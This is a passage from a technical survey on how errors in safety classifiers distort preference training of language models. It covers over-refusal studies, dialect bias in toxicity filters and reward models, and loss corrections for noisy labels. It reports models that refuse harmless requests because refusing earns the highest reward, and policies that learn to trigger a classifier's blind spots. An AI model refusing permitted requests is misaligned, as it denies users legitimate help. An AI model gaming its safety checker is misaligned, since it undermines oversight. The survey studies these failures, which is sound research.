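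Over-refusal was common in finished models too. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 1,100 harmless requests that sound harmful. Two leading models of the time, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully complied with fewer than half. This result overstates how often models would refuse users' harmless requests, because the researchers kept only requests that at least one model had already refused.

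Their training experiment is more relevant to fixing one-sided data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 general examples, and 57.4% of its responses to the test were safe and useful. Adding 1,300 worked answers to requests of this kind raised the figure to 98.8%, with no loss of safety on harmful prompts. But the same method had generated both the training and test requests. The gain was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless requests, where the score rose from 44.6% to 64.7%.

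### When the wording of the refusal is to blame

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, propose instead that over-refusal comes from the form of the refusals and would occur even with perfect labels. Refusals in safety datasets usually open with a stock sentence and then give reasons. The researchers varied only the structure of the responses to 256 harmful prompts, mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture.

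| Response to harmful prompts in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered, two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2%, 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4%, 5% |

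The share of harmless prompts answered rose by 32 percentage points when one stock refusal sentence was removed. A polite opening that didn't hint at refusal lowered the share nearly as much as the stock refusal did, so repetition seems to be a large part of the problem. A model can learn to produce the same few opening words whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill", without learning why the request was harmful.

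To test this, Kim and Kim attached the stock refusal only to training prompts that contained one chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while models trained with other keywords stayed at 88% or above. The result for "money" is less convincing, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% with that keyword but also fell to 42% with any of the other four. The difference between 36% and 42% is only three of the 50 test prompts used for each keyword.

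The template effect is large enough that a developer who sees over-refusal should not assume the classifier caused it. The two causes may also reinforce each other. If a classifier wrongly flags an answer about shooting photographs, training on the resulting preference pair further strengthens the link between the word "shoot" and the stock refusal.

A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of refusal wording. Two models would train on human-checked refusal pairs, and two on the same number of pairs labelled by the classifier. For each label source, one model would train on stock refusals and the other on refusals that give reasons specific to the request. Kim and Kim varied the wording and Zbib and colleagues varied the mix of data, but neither team varied the share of wrong labels.

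The pattern of refusals would also help tell the two causes apart. If false positives cause the refusals, they should be most common on the subjects where the classifier's false-positive rate is highest, and training with a different classifier should change which subjects are affected. Refusals caused by the template should instead occur on prompts with words that are common in truly harmful prompts, whichever classifier chose the pairs. Many test prompts can't distinguish the two causes, because a question about killing a Python process, for example, could be flagged by the classifier and also resemble a harmful prompt. Harmless prompts that the classifier flags for some other reason, such as dialect, would be more informative.

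### What a pair of ordinary answers teaches

When both responses are ordinary answers, a false positive on a safe one often creates a preference pair in which both responses are actually safe. If the errors are random, these pairs don't consistently favour any kind of response, but if a feature makes false positives more likely, they consistently favour responses without it.

Let *f* be the probability that the classifier flags a given kind of response, and suppose the developer keeps a pair only if the classifier flags exactly one of the two. If errors are random within each kind, the odds that a response of kind A loses to one of kind B are

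$$\frac{f_A(1-f_B)}{f_B(1-f_A)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model fits this exactly and gives each kind of response a reward of ln((1−*f*)/*f*), the log-odds that the classifier passes it. The reward doesn't depend on how common each kind is. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by its odds of passing raised to the power 1/β.

In the table below, 20% of the model's safe responses initially have some harmless feature, such as a dialect or a mention of religion. The classifier flags 5% of safe responses that lack the feature, and β is 0.5.

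| FPR on safe responses with the feature | Share of mixed safe pairs that reject the feature | Safe responses with the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 68% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 93% | 0.2% |

In the third row, the classifier passes four out of five responses with the feature, yet training almost eliminates them. Much of this loss comes from dropping tied verdicts. In most pairs of safe responses, the classifier passes both, which is evidence that the feature is acceptable, but the training data excludes those pairs. If the model instead trained online with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the feature would remain in 16% of safe responses at the same β.

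These figures assume that the model can recognise the feature and that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Helpfulness data may also counteract the effect. But the second row assumes only a doubled false positive rate, the largest disparity that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 for tweets in African American English.

### Toxicity filters in 2021

The clearest evidence that language models inherit this kind of bias predates DPO. Two groups used toxicity classifiers to make language models less offensive by filtering, steering the model during generation, or fine-tuning on text labelled non-toxic.

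Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

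Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting of another steering method. Crowdworkers also judged that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity data, in which annotators unfamiliar with the dialect had marked it as toxic and many of the toxic comments were attacks on minorities.

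In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained models from scratch on web pages that Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, had scored as safe. A model trained on unfiltered data predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Filtering worsened predictions for both, but more for text about women. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and its predictions worsened the most.

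The same study found that most of the flags left after strong detoxification were mistakes. Human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores, and 30.2% of the strictest model's flagged outputs contained the word "gay". A developer who used those flags to build new preference pairs would mostly be training the model to avoid the subject, so repeated rounds of classifier labelling become riskier as the model gets safer.

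Welbl and colleagues point out that measuring how well a model predicts text can also fail to show that it avoids a subject. If a model becomes ten times less likely to produce a particular 100-token text, its total loss on that text rises by ln 10, which is only 0.023 per token. Counting how often the model raises the subject in its own responses is a more sensitive test.

### Dialect and identity in reward models

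More recent studies have tested the reward models used in preference training for dialect bias, with conflicting results. Mire and colleagues used a program to rewrite mainstream responses in African American Language, and all 17 reward models they tested scored the mainstream versions higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. All 17 also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt was in the dialect. On tweets written by people, however, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Awkward machine translation may explain some of the penalty, but the tweets are also unlike the text that reward models normally score.

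*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems in both dialects. Eight gave scores that differed by dialect, but the differences were small and their direction varied with the type of problem. The test varied the question and kept the answer the same. Preference training compares answers to the same question, so a penalty that depends only on the question cancels out, and the model learns nothing about dialect from it.

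In a second, more relevant test in the same paper, Yang asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored single words and word fragments as answers. Those found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in standard English, which is the opposite of what a blanket penalty on dialect words would have produced.

A bias against identity terms has more support. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used the same question to rank words, and the two models it examines in detail gave very low scores to words such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". The paper suggests that these words appear too often in unsafe or rejected training examples, much as they did in the older toxicity datasets. But both nouns are often used as insults, so a low score for either as a one-word answer is weaker evidence of bias than a low score for a respectful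 paragraph about the same people.

Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a chat model on the scores they measured. The mathematics and the 2021 experiments imply that a biased reward model leads to a biased policy, but a direct test with DPO would require counting dialect and identity terms in the model's responses before and after training.

### Paying the model to answer

If the classifier's verdict is the whole reward, refusing is the safest way to earn it. Suppose the classifier never flags a refusal and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers at random. A refusal then gets a reward of 1, and a harmless answer gets 0.95 on average. That difference multiplies the odds of refusing a harmless prompt by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.01.

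The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a model that was trained on the guard's verdict alone and became almost perfectly safe by refusing extremely often. Its scores in mathematics, coding and science barely changed, so it did not refuse everything. The team's hybrid reward, which penalises refusals, avoided the problem and still raised the safety rate from about 60% to over 97%. But the hybrid gives a wrongly flagged answer a lower score than a refusal can get, so refusing a harmless prompt still gets the highest reward if the guard flags every useful answer.

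Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate reward for answering. A safe response gets 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a harmless prompt that sounds sensitive. On these harmless prompts, any response that complies gets another 1.0, even if Qwen3Guard flags it as unsafe.

| How the reward treats the prompt | Refusal | Answer the guard passes | Answer the guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive but harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
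| Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

A false positive on a response to a sensitive prompt no longer teaches the model to refuse, because the flagged answer still earns twice as much as a refusal. But the model still learns to avoid the feature that triggered the flag, because an answer without it earns 1.5.

For Qwen3-8B, average over-refusal on five test sets rose from 5.1% to 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 4.3% after reinforcement learning with this reward. Nearly three-quarters of that fall came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the sensitive training prompts. Refusals also fell on XSTest and OKTest, but the final model still refused slightly more often than the original on both (5.6% compared with 3.2% on XSTest, and 7.0% compared with 5.3% on OKTest). Qwen3Guard also classified the test responses, so any systematic errors it made during training would carry over into the results.

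To compute the reward, a developer must know which prompts are harmless. Wang and colleagues took this from the datasets the prompts came from. If a developer used the classifier's labels instead, each mistake would put a prompt in the wrong row of the table. For a harmless prompt in the "harmful" row, refusing scores at least as high as any answer and higher than an answer the guard flags. The guard may well flag the answer, since it can react to the same words there as in the prompt. A harmful prompt in the "harmless" row is worse, because even a harmful answer that the guard catches earns 1.0, compared with 0.5 for refusing.

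If the example classifier's error rates applied to prompts, the model would get no reward for answering 4,500 of the 90,000 harmless prompts and would be rewarded for answering 2,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. The reward would then be wrong on the same prompts that the classifier already gets wrong. Labels from the source dataset or human reviewers can be wrong too, but their errors are less likely to fall on the same prompts as the classifier's.

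## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can change the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average. When researchers flip preference labels at random, such corrections recover much of the lost performance. They help far less with pairs built by a safety classifier, because few of those pairs are flipped and many of the errors are systematic.

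### Backward and forward corrections

Natarajan and colleagues, whose 2013 work on noisy labels set the condition that *J* must be above zero, also worked out how to correct the loss when the two error rates differ. Let ℓ_unsafe be a learner's loss on a response if the right label is "unsafe", and ℓ_safe its loss if the right label is "safe". In place of the ordinary loss, the learner gets a mixture of the two:

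$$\tilde\ell_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{(1-\text{FPR})\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \text{FNR}\,\ell_{\text{safe}}}{J} \qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{passed}} = \frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,\ell_{\text{safe}} - \text{FPR}\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}{J}$$

The backward correction replaces the loss for each classifier label with a weighted combination of ℓ_unsafe and ℓ_safe. For the example classifier, which has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, the loss is 1.27 ℓ_unsafe − 0.27 ℓ_safe for a flagged response and 1.07 ℓ_safe − 0.07 ℓ_unsafe for a passed one. The classifier flags a truly unsafe response 80% of the time and passes it 20% of the time, so the ℓ_safe terms cancel on average and the expected loss is exactly ℓ_unsafe. Likewise, the expected loss for a truly safe response is ℓ_safe.

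In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017) describe a forward correction, which changes the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives a response probability *p* of being unsafe, the predicted probability of a flag is FPR + *Jp*. Training compares this probability with the classifier's verdict. When the model is certain a response is unsafe, it therefore predicts only an 80% chance of a flag, so the classifier's usual rate of misses doesn't train it to be less certain.

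Both corrections fit pipelines in which one classifier verdict decides each label, such as those that pair an answer with a refusal. Without correction, training in these pipelines stopped at margins of 1.39 for refusing and 2.94 for answering. With either correction, both margins keep growing as they would with perfect labels, provided the errors are random and occur at exactly the assumed rates.

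### The same corrections for preference pairs

In most preference data, a single flip rate ε applies to both directions. Let *L*(*m*) = −log σ(*m*) be the ordinary DPO loss, where *m* is the margin by which the model favours the response labelled as chosen. The robust DPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues is the backward correction with both rates set to ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

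Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, looks almost the same but has a plus sign and no denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

This is label smoothing, which treats every label as only 1 − ε certain.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that is the forward correction apart from a constant:

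$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A symmetric loss needs no estimate of ε at all. Nishimori and colleagues use losses for which ℓ(*m*) + ℓ(−*m*) always equals the same constant *K*. Random flips then turn the average loss into

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K$$

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(*m*) = σ(−*m*).

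The table compares these losses when 20% of labels are flipped and the model already favours the safe response by a margin of 2. Each entry is the push on that margin, and positive values widen it. With correct labels, ordinary DPO would give a push of +0.119.

| Loss | Correctly labelled pair | Flipped pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +0.119 | −0.881 | −0.081 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.081 | −0.681 | −0.201 |
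| Robust DPO | +0.453 | −1.214 | +0.119 |
| Forward correction | +0.086 | −0.232 | +0.023 |
| Sigmoid loss | +0.105 | −0.105 | +0.063 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO pushes the margin back down once it passes 1.39, the balance point for that flip rate. Conservative DPO shrinks the margin further. Its label smoothing pushes the margin down above 1.39 even on a correctly labelled pair, and on noisy data the flips and the smoothing together bring the margin to 0.75. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident, but it does not undo the flips.

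Robust DPO exactly recovers the average push that correct labels would give. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds ε/(1−2ε), here 0.333, to the push of every pair. This strengthens correct pairs' push in the right direction and flipped pairs' push in the wrong one. Since correct pairs are more common, the net addition makes up for what the flips took away.

### The price in variance

The average push of robust DPO is small compared with the pushes that make it up. In the example, the push from one pair has a standard deviation of

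$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.67$$

which is more than five times the average. It takes about 125 similar pairs before the average push is two standard errors above zero. With 40% flips, it takes about 1,700. The noise also stays the same as the margin grows, while the average push keeps falling, so the last stage of training is the noisiest.

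Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded if the loss is not divided by 1−2ε. But leaving out the division shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so distinguishing the signal from the noise takes just as many pairs.

A second problem arises when a model can memorise individual pairs. In this example, robust DPO's push on a pair never falls below 0.333, however well the model already fits the label. The loss on the pair therefore has no lower limit, and a model that memorises the flipped pairs can keep moving in the wrong direction on all of them. The theory behind robust DPO rules this out by assuming that the model's scores are bounded.

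The forward correction behaves better here. Its push fades as the model's margin against a label grows, falling to about 0.05 at a margin of 4, where ordinary DPO would push by 0.98. Its largest possible push is 0.33 with ε at 20% and only 0.10 with ε at 40%, so Wang and colleagues also test a version rescaled to a maximum of 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the forward loss is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels, but this bias doesn't matter much because the loss still has its minimum in the right place, as *When Human Preferences Flip* proves for known flip rates.

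The sigmoid loss never pushes in the wrong direction on average, but it discards information about how strong each preference is. If 60% of labellers would prefer one response, the loss keeps raising its margin, just as it would if 99% did. Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee covers only the order of the responses, not the size of the rewards. For a clear choice between a safe and an unsafe response, the order may be all a developer needs. For helpfulness, the lost information is a drawback, because a slightly better answer should get only a slightly higher reward.

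### Training against the worst case

Kim and colleagues take a different approach. They begin with a recorded probability *q* that one response is better, and train against the least favourable probability within a set distance of it. If the model already favours that response, the worst case is

$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ controls the size of the allowed error. With ρ = 0.1, a recorded preference of 80% becomes 67%, and the margin settles at 0.72 instead of 1.39. A recorded preference of 60% becomes 45%, which would reverse it. The adversary switches sides if the model begins to favour the other response, so the margin for such a doubtful pair stays at zero.

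This method makes the model more cautious but does not restore the margins that flipped labels removed. It also has no effect with yes-or-no labels, because *q* is then 1, the term under the square root is zero, and the loss is ordinary DPO. A developer would have to use the classifier's probability instead, and the model would still learn from the classifier's confident errors.

Earlier methods of this type allow the whole mix of prompts and responses to shift, as well as the labels. Kim and colleagues argue that this guards against prompts the model will rarely receive, and that it requires rough approximations. One such method, Dr.DPO, nevertheless does well in other researchers' tests.

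### Results with random flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83, while robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The correction also helped when they applied it to a reward model and then ran PPO, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94. Label smoothing, which had lowered the score in conservative DPO, raised it to 0.87 with PPO.

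Wang and colleagues compared more methods on larger models. They used GPT-5 to choose between each trained model's responses and those of the fine-tuned model it started from. For Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged the win rates over two datasets and three levels of added label flips (0%, 20% and 40%). The average win rate was 71.4% for ordinary DPO, 70.7% for conservative DPO, 84.7% for robust DPO, 85.3% for Dr.DPO, and 85.9% for their own forward correction, or 86.3% when rescaled.

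The corrected losses differ by less than two points, so their ranking may not mean much. The gains were strikingly large even without added label flips, with the forward correction winning 86.3% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and ordinary DPO winning 72.2%. Mistakes already in the human preference data could explain this gap, but the new loss also changes how strongly each pair affects the model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

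### Setting the flip rate wrongly

If a share *q̃* of the recorded labels favour a response and the developer assumes a flip rate of ε, both the backward and the forward correction aim for

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{\tilde q - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, with both error rates equal to ε, so it can produce impossible values. The table shows the margins when the true flip rate is 20%.

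| Assumed flip rate | True preference 60% | True preference 90% | True preference 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| 30% | 0.62 | no limit | no limit |
| 40% | 1.39 | no limit | no limit |

Setting the assumed error rate too low corrects only part of the shrinkage. Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high is harmless for their loss, and they recommend a rate high enough to cover the likely noise. Their proof assumes that one response in every pair is certainly better, as in the last column. This is reasonable for pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, but not for the helpfulness pairs that developers usually train on at the same time. For weaker preferences, a high setting exaggerates the margin, more than tripling it for a 60% preference when the assumed rate is 40%.

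Overestimating the error rate is riskier with robust DPO than with the forward correction. If the assumed rate is 30% and the true rate is 20%, robust DPO's average push on a pair whose true preference is certain never falls below 0.25, so the margin keeps growing until training ends or something else limits it. With the forward correction, the push fades as the margin grows.

Many developers do not know the flip rate and choose it by trial and error. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the most accurate rankings on held-out pairs. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. If a classifier labelled the held-out pairs too, this procedure would select the rate that best reproduces the classifier's systematic errors.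 Testing each rate on a few hundred human-labelled pairs would be a better guide.

### What a flip correction leaves in place

The flip rate is easy to calculate for the example classifier, but correcting for it makes almost no difference. When the developer drops tied verdicts, the flip rate is 1.3%, or between about 1.0% and 1.7% given the uncertainty in an FNR measured on 300 unsafe responses. At 1.3%, robust DPO adds only 0.013 to each push. At an unsafe base rate of 10%, nearly 37% of the pairs are spurious, and the correction does not address them.

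The algebra shows why. If two equally safe responses appear in random order, the average robust DPO loss for the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(m) + L(-m)\big]$$

whatever the value of ε. That is also the average under ordinary DPO, so training pulls the two responses towards equal rewards just as strongly as before. A symmetric loss ignores such pairs on average, and this may be a better reason to use one on classifier-built data than its resistance to flips.

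No loss in the table can remove a systematic preference between two safe responses, and a flip correction can strengthen it. In the earlier example of a harmless feature that doubled the chance of a false positive, responses with the feature lost 68% of the mixed safe pairs, and ordinary DPO cut their share of safe responses from 20% to 5.3%. If a developer sees that many pairs look wrong and sets ε to 20%, the corrected loss treats the 68% as an 80% preference weakened by noise, and the share falls to 1.6%.

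Using the classifier's average error rates causes a similar problem when each answer is paired with a refusal. The classifier that wrongly flags 23% of safe answers on one subject and 3% on the rest has an average rate of 5%. On the first subject, correcting for the average slightly lowers the margin in favour of answering, from 1.21 to 1.15, because the loss counts most of the extra flags as evidence of real harm. On the other subjects, the correction removes any limit on the margin, so the gap between the subjects widens.

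### Correcting each verdict instead

A developer might try to correct the verdicts themselves before turning them into rewards. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the unbiased estimate of whether a response is unsafe is

$$\frac{\text{flag} - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

After the correction, a flag from the example classifier scores 1.27 and a pass scores −0.07. These scores average 1 for truly unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, which are the correct values. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a safety reward of −0.27 for a flagged response and 1.07 for a passed one.

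The correction only shifts and rescales the reward. The shift cancels out when training compares responses to the same prompt, but the rescaling widens the gap between a pass and a flag from 1 to 1.33, which has the same effect as lowering β by a quarter. With random errors and β = 0.5, the unsafe share after training falls from 2.4% to 1.5%, but setting β to 0.375 would give the same reduction without any correction. In a pipeline that also rewards helpfulness, the rescaling gives safety more weight, which the developer could set directly.

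If the classifier always misses the same unsafe responses, the correction doesn't lower the floor either. Those responses and the safe responses that the classifier passes all receive a corrected score of 1.07. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the preference pairs built from them stay the same.

The correction becomes useful when the developer knows separate error rates for recognisable groups of responses. Suppose the FPR is 20% for safe responses in a certain dialect and 5% for others, with an FNR of 20% for both. A passed response then earns a corrected reward of 1.33 in the dialect and 1.07 otherwise, and safe responses average exactly 1 in both groups. Reinforcement learning responds to average rewards, so the penalty on the dialect disappears. Ranking single responses by their corrected rewards would be a mistake, because a passed response in the dialect would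 outrank every passed response outside it.

Group rates cannot make up for a classifier having almost no signal in a group. For a style in which it misses 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, *J* is 0.15, and the gap between a pass and a flag grows to 6.7, which magnifies each mistake by the same factor. If the classifier misses every unsafe response in that style, the correction has no signal to magnify.

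### Learning the error rate of each pair

Several methods try to estimate a separate error rate for each pair from the training data, but the labels alone are not enough to determine it. If 70% of the labels on similar pairs favour one response, the true preference might be 70% with no labels flipped, 90% with 25% flipped, or 100% with 30% flipped. Every method therefore has to add an assumption.

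The flipping-aware DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip* uses the forward correction with a different ε for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts ε from the two responses' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between this flip model and the language model. When the predicted ε exceeds 50%, the language model's training update reverses and favours the rejected response.

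The proof that the flip model converges assumes that its features vary enough to tell their effects apart and that the language model already predicts the true preferences. The second assumption is circular, since the purpose of training is to learn those preferences. In practice, the researchers work around this by first training the language model's flip estimates in a warm-up period. With 20% flips on one dataset, leaving out the warm-up lowered ranking accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

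For their main tests, they flipped every pair to which another logistic model assigned a flip probability above 80%. The next table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues, who flipped labels uniformly. All win rates are against the starting model, with 40% of labels flipped. The datasets and judges differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Loss | Uniform flips, Llama-3.2-3B | Feature-dependent flips, Llama-3.1-8B | Feature-dependent flips, Mistral-7B |
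|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 69.8% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 70.9% | 56.1% | 34.6% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 55.9% | 36.7% |
| The paper's own method | 85.6% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

Robust DPO gained almost 15 points when label flips were uniform and almost nothing when they depended on the responses. This is the clearest evidence against applying a constant-rate correction to a classifier's systematic errors.

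The flipping-aware method's success is harder to generalize to safety classifiers. The simulated flips came from the same simple kind of model that the method fits. The learned flip model used only length, yet its estimates had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities, so length must have accounted for most of the flips. Length may not predict a safety classifier's errors on dialect or story-like responses. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the small model Pythia-1B had a win rate of 66.9% when trained with the method and 67.0% when trained with ordinary DPO.

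Wang and colleagues argue that their loss also covers flip rates that vary from pair to pair, as long as the developer sets ε no lower than the highest rate. This requires preferences to be certain. It also fails wherever more than half the labels are wrong, because ε has to stay below 50%. It would therefore fail in the earlier example where all the flips fell on one subject, since 62.5% of that subject's labels were wrong.

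### Learning how much to trust each pair

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* gives each pair a weight instead of an error rate. Weighting labels in one direction by *g*₊ and labels in the other by *g*₋ moves the margin by log(*g*₊/*g*₋), and the right ratio exactly cancels the effect of the flips. For example, if one response is preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, labels that favour that response need 3.2 times the weight of labels that favour the other.

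A small network learns the weights from the implied rewards of the two responses. In the theoretical version, the network improves by checking the trained model against a set of clean labels, which must be representative of the training data. The practical version uses no clean labels. Instead, it translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and rewards weights that lead the model to rank the two responses the same way for both versions of the prompt.

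The team trained Llama-2-7B with each method and had GPT-5.1 compare the resulting responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy labels. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons each method won. The rest were ties or losses.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | Summaries, 40% flips | Dialogue, 20% flips | Dialogue, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 14.1% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 13.1% |
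| Robust DPO | 45.4% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 41.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| Learned weights | 61.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 40.6% |

Conservative DPO lost more comparisons than it won in every setting, as its double shrinkage would suggest. The learned weights did best in most settings, but they were much less able to identify flipped pairs when many labels were flipped. On dialogue with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.54 and flipped pairs 0.39. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

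Consistency is also a weak substitute for correctness. A model that has learned to reject a dialect will usually do so for both versions of a prompt, so the test would favour the weights that led it to learn this. The labels in this experiment were flipped at random, and the predictions of a model that generalises well tend to differ from the flipped labels. The same can't be expected when the errors follow a pattern.

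*CompassDPO* (2026) is closer to the subject of safety, because it tests four models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. After a warm-up, the method uses the model's own margins to find pairs whose labels conflict with the direction in which the model is moving, and mixes in some of the opposite loss for a limited number of them. It also limits the influence of pairs with very high losses, without discarding them. The paper reports better robustness than ordinary DPO and other variants, including on safety tests unlike the training data. It also reports that the benefit was largest when the researchers flipped labels.

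CompassDPO depends on the model's early direction being right. In the subject where 62.5% of labels are wrong, the model would probably fit the incorrect majority, making the correct labels look like errors. Giving less weight to pairs that conflict with the model's preferences would then weaken the only evidence against the classifier's mistake. Learned weights and flip rates estimated from the model's margins carry the same risk. Correct labels for rare harms could also be discounted if the rest of the data trains the model to predict otherwise.

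### Corrected rewards in online training

In GRPO, a constant-rate correction has no effect if the developer applies it to the rewards before computing the advantages. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation within each group removes both changes. Gupta and Joshi note that the two published methods therefore apply their corrections after this step.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates what the standard deviation would have been without errors and uses it to rescale the advantages. On average, the correction recovers the gradient that error-free labels would give, exactly for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and approximately for standard GRPO. In both cases, if error rates are constant, it changes the size of each prompt's update but not its average direction. For the example classifier, the update becomes about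 1.5 times as large on prompts where 10% of responses are unsafe and 3.1 times as large where 1% are. This offsets the slowdown that Rad and colleagues' equation predicts.

Larger updates are noisier, especially when the group is small. In the earlier example of one wrong flag among 16 safe responses, estimating the clean standard deviation from those verdicts alone would change the flagged response's advantage from −3.9 to about −9.8. The estimated variance can be negative, so the method sets a minimum for it.

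*Noise-corrected GRPO* measures the error rates on a set of labelled examples. According to Gupta and Joshi, it improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points when reward models supplied the rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) offers a backward and a forward correction. The backward correction needs both error rates and becomes noisy as *J* shrinks. The forward correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which corresponds to a safety classifier's FPR. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, small model.

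In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The first result shows that a correction can still help when the checker's errors depend to some extent on the form of the answer, at least when the developer keeps measuring the error rate as the model changes.

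The forward correction failed when the label errors matched the model's own, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Zhu and Kang, whose study Gupta and Joshi also cover, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. An overall rate measures how many labels are wrong, but training also required information about which ones. The same failure may occur with a safety judge built from the same base model as the policy if both treat the same harmful explanation as harmless.

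Neither correction has been tested on a checker whose mistakes the model can learn to trigger. Such mistakes ruined models in the experiments with "python", and the calculation for persistent misses gives little reason to expect either correction to prevent this. As the policy moves towards responses that the classifier always passes, the classifier's FNR on new responses rises and *J* falls. A correction based on the old rates then amplifies a training signal that no longer steers the policy away from harm.

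## Repairing the labels before training

A corrected loss uses average error rates and leaves every wrong label in the data. A developer can instead change or remove wrong labels before training, which also deals with spurious pairs. The repairs that take the least effort use only the classifier's own scores, and those that take the most need human reviewers. Errors the classifier makes confidently and consistently are the hardest to repair with little effort.

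### Moving the threshold

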